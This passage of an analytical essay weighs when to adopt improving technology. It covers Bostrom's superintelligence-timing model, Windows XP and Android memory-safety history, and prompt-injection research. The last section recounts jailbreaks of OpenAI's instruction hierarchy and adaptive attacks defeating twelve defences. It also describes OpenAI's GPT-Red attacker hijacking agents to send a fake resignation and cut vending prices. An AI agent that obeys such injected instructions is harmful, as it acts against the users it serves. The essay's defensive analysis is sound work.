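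Smith and Ulu also prove a rule that requires no forecast. If a buyer can upgrade later and adoption costs something, the buyer should adopt any technology that pays for itself within one period. With a $20,000 upgrade cost, the email company should therefore upgrade at month 6, when the new model saves $60,000 before the next release, and at month 9, when it saves $30,000. At month 12 the saving is only $15,000, so the company has to look further ahead, and waiting until month 15 turns out to be better.

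Smith and Ulu find, as in their earlier model, that the one-time buyer is more likely to wait when future versions look more promising. They suggest this may be why companies such as Apple are reluctant to promote future products.

More surprisingly, a better *current* product can also be a reason to wait. In another of their examples, a buyer with eight periods left owns a technology worth 1.1 per period and can buy a new one for 9.5. The quality of the new one rises towards 10, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it starts at 6.0, the buyer should buy immediately and again in the fourth period. If it starts at 6.5, the buyer should wait one period, buy once and keep that version to the end. The higher starting quality leaves less room for improvement, so a second purchase is no longer worthwhile. A buyer who will buy only once has more reason to choose the date carefully. In this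 example, though, choosing the wrong plan would reduce the total value by well under 1%.

The repeat buyer's decision also depends on what it already has. Smith and Ulu show that if adopting is worthwhile for the owner of a good technology, it is also worthwhile for the owner of a worse one who faces the same price and prospects. A company whose staff still answer all the mail should therefore be more willing to adopt a new model than a company that already runs last year's agent. This assumes that installation costs them the same, but it usually costs more for the company without an agent.

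### What firms have done

Weiss tested Rosenberg's argument on firms deciding whether to adopt a new technology, and found empirical support for it. In Weiss's model, a firm can pay in each period to learn more about how large the coming improvement will be. According to Hoppe, a firm that expects a larger improvement is more likely to suspend its decision about the current technology. This is evidence that firms respond to expected improvements, but it doesn't show that they wait for the right length of time.

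Steelmakers were very slow to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance. It was ready in 1949, but Hoppe notes that the first major American producer adopted it only in 1964. The furnace accounted for 12% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. The economist Ulrich Doraszelski argues that such delays could occur because firms wait until a new technology is sufficiently advanced. It is hard to tell from the dates alone whether steelmakers were doing this, since they also had older furnaces that still worked.

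Firms may also wait for each other. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals the technology's quality to all the others. Every firm would prefer someone else to go first, and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts. Companies considering email agents have a similar incentive to wait, because the first to deploy will find out how attackers respond and the others may learn it from the news. But if the first adopter takes business from its rivals, firms may adopt early to get ahead of each other.

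### When delay costs lives

The email company loses money while it waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the harm from waiting is mostly deaths, as it is in the RAND Corporation's model of self-driving cars. The paper considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing, but might also kill everyone. The paper compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

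Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds and stays there, so life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. The model counts only the life-years of people already alive.

If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy on average as long as 1,400 × (1 − risk) is more than 40, which is true at any risk below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

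Waiting can reduce the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and suppose safety research lowers it by a fraction *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). With *m*₀ as the death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ as the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), the expected remaining life is:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

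The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance of success, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Rearranging the formula gives a threshold like Balcer and Lippman's, with launch being best once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%. Waiting another year from there would lower the risk to 16.8% and raise the chance of success by about 2.3% in relative terms, while 2.5% of people would die during that year.

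The threshold doesn't depend on today's risk, which only determines how long it takes to get there. The table gives the threshold for four rates of progress and Bostrom's best delays for four starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
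| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. They are often zero when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Valuing each future year of life 3% less than the year before raises the delay to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical degree of risk aversion raises it to 8.4 years. The result is much less stable when progress is slow. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the 3% discount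 rate alone changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

### Where to put the pause

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, the system is ready today, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows from one rate to the next. This is often the best time to stop waiting, even if considerable risk remains.

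This leads to Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. The advice depends on the burst of progress at the end, which Bostrom assumes in his model. He gives reasons to expect it but no measurements. A deployer can test something similar by comparing whether a month of work on its own agent reduces successful attacks more than a month of waiting for the developer.

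Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know the starting risk and learns about it from tests. A system with a 30% risk, for instance, fails each test with a 30% probability. The decision-maker launches earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, tests raise the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in the third period, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The decision-maker is better off with the tests in both scenarios, but, as with the email company's pilot, only if willing to act on the results.

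### Objections to Bostrom's model

Most critics object to counting only people who are alive today. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that this choice practically determines the answer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If extinction is no worse than the deaths of those now living, and only AI can save them from dying of old age, then obviously they should gamble on it. The commenter adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality.

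Bostrom replies that the paper works out one moral view, which could form part of a more complex one, without claiming that it is right. Bostrom's earlier papers worked out the opposite view, in which future generations matter most. The reader answers that the new paper often states its conclusions without saying that they depend on its moral view, as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy". That criticism seems fair, because a policymaker who read only the conclusions could easily miss how much they depend on that view.

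Suppose that only humanity's long-term survival matters, that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch removes it. Ordinary deaths during the wait no longer count, so in the formula *m*₀ falls from 2.5% to 0.1% and *m*₁ becomes zero. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the threshold drops from 18.6% to 0.9% and the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but any small figure has a similar effect. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) made an earlier calculation from humanity's point of view and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

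Another objection is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit points out in the same discussion that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and he compares the model to surgery done without regard to the patient's wishes. Bostrom answers that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis. His first answer is reasonable, but with the second he concedes much of the point, because people alive today hold that wish too. Commenters disagree about how strong the wish is. One cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

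Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses their own operation, but a superintelligence launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom partly addresses this in his reply to Kulveit, where he says that one can study the consequences of each choice without settling who should make it. But that leaves open whether anyone may launch without asking, even on the best date. The email company has a small version of this problem, since its customers have files at risk but no say in when it deploys.

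The model also assumes that the decision-maker can choose any date and keep to it. Bostrom doubts this and lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful countries, or a short pause might become permanent.

Any deployer that waits for the next release may keep postponing, because people often give far more weight to a cost they face today than to the same cost later. When the launch date arrives, they may decide "not today", and do the same at the next date. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Repeated delay can happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because the people who made the plan may have left and their successors may have their own reasons to delay. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably end such a delay, but that a single dominant organisation could continue it for a long time.

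The email company can protect itself by deciding in advance what attack losses it will accept and on what date its 24 months end. If a release meets that standard and the company still wants to wait, it should at least have to show that something in its forecast has changed.

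## Memory-safety bugs in Windows and Android

Software vendors were making promises about the next version long before AI agents existed. Microsoft launched Windows XP in October 2001 as its most secure system so far. Much of the security trouble in the years that followed came from memory-safety bugs, which are programming errors that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. These bugs form a vulnerability class, a group of weaknesses with the same underlying cause.

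### How a buffer overflow works

A program that asks for a name might reserve 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the answer. Just after the buffer, the computer may store the address of the instruction to run next. If the program doesn't check the length and someone enters 24 bytes, the first 16 fill the buffer and the last eight overwrite the address. An accidental overflow usually just crashes the program, but an attacker can choose the last eight bytes so that they point to code elsewhere in the same input. The computer then runs that code, so a stranger's data controls the program, as with the white-text email.

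C and C++, the languages of most operating systems, leave the length check to the programmer. They also allow other memory-safety bugs, such as using memory after the program has released it. Microsoft (2019) also describes data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing controls the order. Memory-safe languages such as Java, C# and Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Rust, for example, normally stops the program before a write past the end of a buffer can change other data.

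Memory-safety bugs were already known in 2001. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, engineers have known about them for more than half a century, and memory-unsafe code led to a major internet outage in 1988.

### The promise and the first serious flaw

Microsoft's *Industry Rallies Toward Oct. 25th Launch Date of Windows XP* (2001), a press release from May, promised "a new standard in power, reliability, security and simplicity". In eWeek's *Microsoft* (2001), an interview published three days before the launch, Jim Allchin, who ran the company's Platforms Group, called XP "dramatically more secure than Windows 2000 or any of the prior systems". He said Microsoft had automatically searched all the code for possible buffer overflows, removed the ones it found, and turned off many features by default. He also said the company had put an unprotected XP machine on the internet and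 let people attack it, and that nobody had broken in so far.

A week after the launch, Microsoft (2001) patched a minor flaw in Universal Plug and Play, a feature that lets a computer find printers and other devices on its network. On 20 December, eight weeks after the launch, Microsoft (2001) published a critical bulletin about a more serious flaw in the same feature. When a device joins a network, it announces itself with a short message. XP copied part of this message into a buffer without checking the length, so an attacker who sent a malformed announcement could take complete control of the computer. CERT/CC, which coordinates warnings about software flaws, credits the security firm eEye with discovering this flaw.

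This was the kind of bug that Microsoft's automated search was meant to find. Windows 2000 didn't have it because it didn't support Universal Plug and Play, which XP installed and ran by default. A company that had skipped Windows 2000 to wait for a safer system would therefore have got a critical security hole in XP that Windows 2000 lacked.

One flaw doesn't prove Allchin's comparison wrong, since XP could still have had fewer flaws than Windows 2000 overall. XP also came with a firewall that blocked the most far-reaching form of the attack, though it was off on many office networks. But the test with the unprotected machine was weak evidence, because the overflow was presumably there the whole time and the attackers hadn't found it. Attackers need time to learn a new system before they find its first flaws, and *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) calls this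 quiet period after a release the honeymoon. An AI model that resists attacks in its first weeks may have the same advantage.

Companies could avoid the flaw without waiting for another version of Windows. Microsoft offered a patch and advised customers who couldn't install it to turn off Universal Plug and Play. An office that didn't use the feature could have turned it off on the first day and lost almost nothing.

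### The memo, the worms and Service Pack 2

On 15 January 2002, less than four weeks after the bulletin, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints in full. Gates told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. He also promised training for all developers and security reviews throughout the company. Less than three months after the XP launch, he admitted that "no Trustworthy Computing platform exists today".

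Many observers were sceptical. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC complained that Microsoft had always patched the faulty program instead of reconsidering the architecture that caused the problem. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), a guide to judging the company's progress published the week after the memo, argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust.

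The results in 2003 were poor. In January the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread around the world within minutes through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software. In August the Blaster worm used another overflow to infect computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released in April after more than a year of work under the new policy, contained the same overflow.

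A patch fixes one bug, and only on the computers where someone installs it. Microsoft had already published patches for both bugs, six months before Slammer and almost four weeks before Blaster, but many customers hadn't installed them. Allchin had complained in the eWeek interview that some customers were still running systems with year-old holes.

Service Pack 2, a free update to XP, followed in August 2004. It turned the firewall on by default for every connection, which blocked attacks like Blaster from outside. It also pushed users much harder to accept automatic updates and made overflows harder to exploit. Microsoft rebuilt core parts of Windows so that a secret value sat between a buffer and the stored address. An overflow that reached the address would change this value, and the program would detect the change and stop. On processors that supported it, Windows also blocked code from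 running in memory meant for data. Attackers later found ways around both protections, for example by chaining together pieces of code already in the program.

### What a company would have gained by waiting

In early 2000, a company could install Windows 2000 or wait about 20 months for Windows XP. XP had a built-in firewall and fewer features switched on by default, but it also had the flaw in Universal Plug and Play. Waiting would have made no difference to Blaster, which infected both systems.

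A company that waited from XP's launch until Service Pack 2 would have gained more, but it would have waited almost three years. Companies that installed XP at launch got the same improvements in 2004 by downloading the service pack and running some compatibility tests, so in the terms of the email company example, their upgrade cost was close to zero. Waiting only helped a company avoid the attacks in between, and a company already using XP could avoid many of those by installing patches and turning on XP's built-in firewall.

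Waiting for the next full version would have been worse still. Businesses couldn't get Windows Vista until November 2006, five years after XP.

### Patching bugs and removing their cause

Memory-safety bugs were still the main problem long after the memo. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that they made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company gave a public identifier each year. CISA cites a similar share for serious security bugs in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser. Microsoft wrote that the problem was getting worse as its code grew. The steady share doesn't show this by itself, because the share could stay the same while the total fell or the bugs became harder to exploit.

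Google (2024) describes several industry responses to memory-safety bugs. Developers first patched each bug after someone reported it. Then they added protections like those in Service Pack 2, which leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit. They also built tools to find bugs before attackers did, for example by feeding a program random inputs until it crashed. All of these deal with bugs that programmers have already written, and programmers keep writing more. A memory-safe language prevents them from writing most of these bugs.

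Suppose programmers add 100 memory-safety bugs a year to a product, and the bugs survive an average of 2.5 years before someone finds and fixes them. The product then contains about 250 bugs at any time. If the company finds bugs twice as fast, the number falls to 125 and stays there as long as the company keeps up the effort. If it instead stops adding bugs and keeps finding the old ones at the original speed, the number falls by a third in the first year and by 86% within five years.

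Allchin described what Microsoft had done to find overflows, which was a reason to expect fewer of them, but not none. Google argues that a memory-safe language supports a stronger kind of claim, about what the code can and can't do. A deployer can ask which kind of claim a developer is making. So far, developers' claims about prompt injection resemble Allchin's, since models still process instructions and data in one stream.

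### Whether old code gets safer

Patching alone may do little to improve a piece of software. Its bugs should slowly run out as developers fix them, but Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in the same software at a constant rate for years.

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers were known for their attention to security. Starting with version 2.3, from May 1998, they collected the 140 vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years. They then searched old versions of the source code to find when each one first appeared.

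Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. This is not very surprising, because at least 61% of the code in the last version studied hadn't changed since version 2.3. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated the rate at about one every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. The old code got safer, but slowly. Half of the old vulnerabilities that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. The model also estimated that people had found about two thirds of the old vulnerabilities by the end, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

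OpenBSD's developers released a new version every six months. Spread evenly, the decline comes to about 5% per release, so a company would have gained very little by waiting for one more. New code could easily cancel out that gain. Version 2.4 added or changed 420,000 lines, and people found 33 vulnerabilities per million of those lines, compared to 8.6 per million in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter point out that version 2.4 introduced new encryption software, which probably attracted more people looking for flaws. Other versions did much better, and the researchers found no clear trend.

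The study counts only reported bugs, and nobody knows how hard people were looking for them. If people lost interest in the old code, reports would fall even though the bugs were still there. On the other hand, the study's measure of OpenBSD's security leaves out protections that made the remaining bugs less harmful. Ozment and Schechter also chose a project whose developers were unusually careful, so their results may be too optimistic for other software.

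In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox. Both products had fewer known vulnerabilities per line of code as they aged, but newly written code wasn't reliably safer than before. The latest versions may also look better than they are, because people haven't had time to find all their flaws.

This is a reason for a company choosing ordinary software to prefer an older, fully patched version to a brand-new one. It probably applies less to AI models, because a newly trained model can behave differently from the old one on any input, whereas a patch to OpenBSD leaves most of the tested code unchanged.

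### Android's change of language

Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages (Java, Kotlin and Rust), while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place. By Android 13, in 2022, most new code was in a memory-safe language.

The plan depended on code becoming more secure with age, as Ozment and Schechter had measured. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Most memory-safety bugs would therefore be in recent C and C++ code, so Google could remove their main source without rewriting the whole system. Its estimate assumes that bugs disappear exponentially, as in the example of the 250 bugs. Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models didn't fit OpenBSD, so other products may not improve as quickly.

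Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), the 2024 post and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, give these figures:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | no count given | below 20% |

The number of memory-safety bugs reported in Android fell by an average of about 30% a year from 2019 to 2024. It rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds, but memory-safety bugs still made up a smaller share of the total than the year before. The large overall reduction came from following the same policy for five years. Someone who waited one year for the next version of Android would get a useful improvement, but most of the bugs would remain.

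Google noted in its 2022 post that correlation isn't causation and that its team had also improved its tools for finding bugs in C and C++. However, other projects that used such tools didn't see a similar shift. The vulnerability rate in the Rust code is stronger evidence. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++.

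That comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its bugs, and a rate based on a single bug is very uncertain. The figure for C and C++ is about 150 times the density of all vulnerabilities that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD, another system written in C. But Android's Rust code would still have about 33 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than OpenBSD. Switching to Rust didn't slow the programmers down. They spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and medium and large changes in Rust were about four times less likely to need undoing.

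The one potential vulnerability was a buffer overflow in software that reads images. The bug was in a section of Rust code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Google fixed the bug before any public release. A separate protection in Android's memory system would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it, which is one reason Google keeps the older defences.

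Removing one cause of vulnerabilities also leaves the other causes in place. From 2019 to 2022, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than half, but the total in Google's security bulletins stayed at around 20 a month. Judging by Google's figures, other vulnerabilities roughly doubled, from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. Most of these were less dangerous. In 2022, memory-safety bugs made up only 36% of all vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones, so the total understates how much safer Android had become.

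Android users still need patches. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the updates fixed a critical flaw that let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, without the owner doing anything.

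## Prompt injection: what vendors said and what followed

AI companies have mostly said that their new models resist prompt injection better than their old ones, much as Allchin said that Windows XP was more secure than its predecessor. Very few have promised a complete fix, and by the end of 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had said publicly that they didn't have one. A deployer can learn from these statements only by checking exactly what each company promised and how its model did when outsiders attacked it.

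### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., April 2024), six OpenAI researchers argued that prompt injection works because language models lack privilege levels and treat every instruction as if it came with an administrator's rights. An operating system, by contrast, doesn't let a web page run commands with those rights.

They proposed ranking text by its source. The system message, written by whoever builds the application, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools, such as web pages and search results. In the email company's case, "answer customers' questions, be polite" would go in the system message, and a stranger's email would arrive as tool output, which ranks lowest.

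Most lower-ranked instructions are harmless, and a model should follow them. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should speak Spanish. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction or refuse. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both kinds. For harmless instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated any instruction on a web page as conflicting, and used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to plant such instructions in search results.

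The paper says this "drastically increases robustness". Scores improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than a browser. The model kept its general abilities, though it refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. The training also worked much better than writing the ranking into the system message. But the researchers concluded that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

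OpenAI sounded more confident in July 2024, when it released GPT-4o mini, its first model with the hierarchy. According to Qian, a reporter for BTW, OpenAI's Olivier Godement said the technique would prevent the well-known trick of telling a chatbot to ignore all previous instructions. This is the closest OpenAI came to promising a fix, and it covered only that one trick. TechRadar made the protection sound broader, reporting in *ChatGPT won't let you give it instruction amnesia anymore* that the model would reject any prompt that tried to misalign its behaviour.

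The security researcher Johann Rehberger spent a weekend testing the new model. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, on Embrace The Red, he concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary" and mentioned that someone had already posted a way around the protection. In a note with the same title, Willison summarized the finding as the protection having "little impact at all on common prompt injection approaches".

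Rehberger's result is compatible with the gains Wallace and colleagues measured. The model learned the ranking from examples, so it follows the ranking more often than before. But nothing in the software forces it to, and an attacker needs to find only one case where it doesn't.

OpenAI was still working on the hierarchy with GPT-5 Mini. In one of OpenAI's tests of conflicts between the system message and the user, the model scored 0.84 out of 1. Further training raised this to 0.95 but lowered the model's score for how much people liked its answers from 0.46 to 0.40. In June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proposed a ranking with five levels because earlier published methods stopped at three or four.

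### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Researchers and companies had also published many other defences, often reporting very low attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them that October, and its findings were damaging. The 14 researchers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Most of the papers proposing the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues thought those figures came from weak tests, in which the defenders replayed a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence. They instead tested each defence with attacks adapted to it. Some of these attacks were automated, and others came from more than 500 people in an online competition.

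| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording that marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or tells the model to resist | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate program that screens inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
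| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks in a standard fixed set succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same kind of task. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks.

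These numbers aren't forecasts for the email company. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and when they tested the screening programs, they let the attacker see how suspicious the program found each attempt. A stranger who sends one email gets no such help. RPO and Circuit Breakers also deal mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, and the tests differed too much to rank the defences. The researchers still see some use in screening programs because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But the results undermine the 1% or 2% that a vendor might advertise. A company that reads such a figure should ask whether the testers tried to beat that particular defence.

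On a selection of scenarios and defences, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

### Statements from late 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that reads pages and clicks for the user, in the same month. Its launch post said little about prompt injection, which was Willison's main complaint in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then addressed the problem directly, calling it "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Stuckey listed the company's protections and gave a long-term goal, that people should be able to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague. Stuckey gave no date for this goal and no test for whether OpenAI had reached it.

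Willison welcomed the admission but doubted the protections, because in application security "99% is a failing grade". A determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Fortune (2025) reported that users were already sharing attacks that worked on Atlas.

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI instead promised gradual improvement, aiming to make Atlas "meaningfully more secure with every iteration".

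The post also reports that OpenAI had trained a model to attack the browser agent. In one test, this model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used attacks of this kind to train an updated agent, which it had already released to all Atlas users. As with Service Pack 2, early users got the improvement without buying anything new, though they had used the weaker version until then.

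Anthropic made a bolder claim in November, when *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry". But in a companion post, Anthropic described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. The first claim only compares the model with others, and the top-ranked model can still fail often.

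Later tests supported the ranking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's answer to the user. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Attempts succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Anthropic helped design the competition, but so did rival AI companies.

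That contest didn't include Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro. A separate benchmark by Gray Swan included it, and Opus 4.5 again did better than its competitors. But The Decoder reports that strong attacks still got through 63% of the time if the attacker had 100 attempts. A company would have made a serious mistake if it had taken "harder to trick" to mean that the model was difficult to trick.

### The comparison with SQL injection

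Between these two announcements, on 8 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's argument that prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection because language models, unlike databases, can't keep commands and data apart. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because they also have remedies that enforce this separation.

David C prefers to compare a language model with a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable" and advises buyers to be wary of any claim that a product stops prompt injection.

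The history of SQL injection also shows how long a solvable problem can last. People first described it in the 1990s, and according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults made it rare on websites. A company that refused to connect a database to its website until the danger passed would have waited well over ten years, even though a full remedy existed. Any structural fix for prompt injection would also have to reach the products that companies buy.

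### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues had concluded from older work on image recognition that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks does not protect it against new ones. Training has produced real robustness only when an attacker keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, and then only against the kinds of attack used in the training.

OpenAI did roughly this on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes an attacking model that learned by playing against a group of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls something an outsider might control, such as a web page banner or the body of an email, and the exercise defines what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when a defender fails, while a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gains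 nothing by refusing all work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 and keeps GPT-Red internal.

To test GPT-Red, OpenAI rebuilt the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues and had both GPT-Red and human testers attack an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It succeeded in 84% of them, and the humans succeeded in 13%.

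These are rates per scenario, which rise with the number of attempts, and a program can make far more attempts than a person. So the result doesn't prove that GPT-Red's individual attacks were six times as effective. This hardly matters to a deployer, because GPT-5.1 had the weaknesses whether or not people found them. Someone who had seen only the human result would have thought the model was safe in 87% of the scenarios, when the true figure was at most 16%.

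The result also contradicted the accepted view that people are better attackers than automated systems. Nasr and colleagues had found people ahead in October 2025, and Anthropic wrote in its November post that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. Eight months later, people did far worse than automated systems, at least in this test.

In another trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and could practise on a simulated copy. It then achieved all three of its aims on the real machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Anthropic had taken some comfort from real attackers usually being unable to practise on the exact system they want to break, but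 in this trial a close copy was enough.

OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, its "most robust model to prompt injections to date". It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat. The email company has to worry about indirect injections, which arrive in material the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often in OpenAI's own tests.

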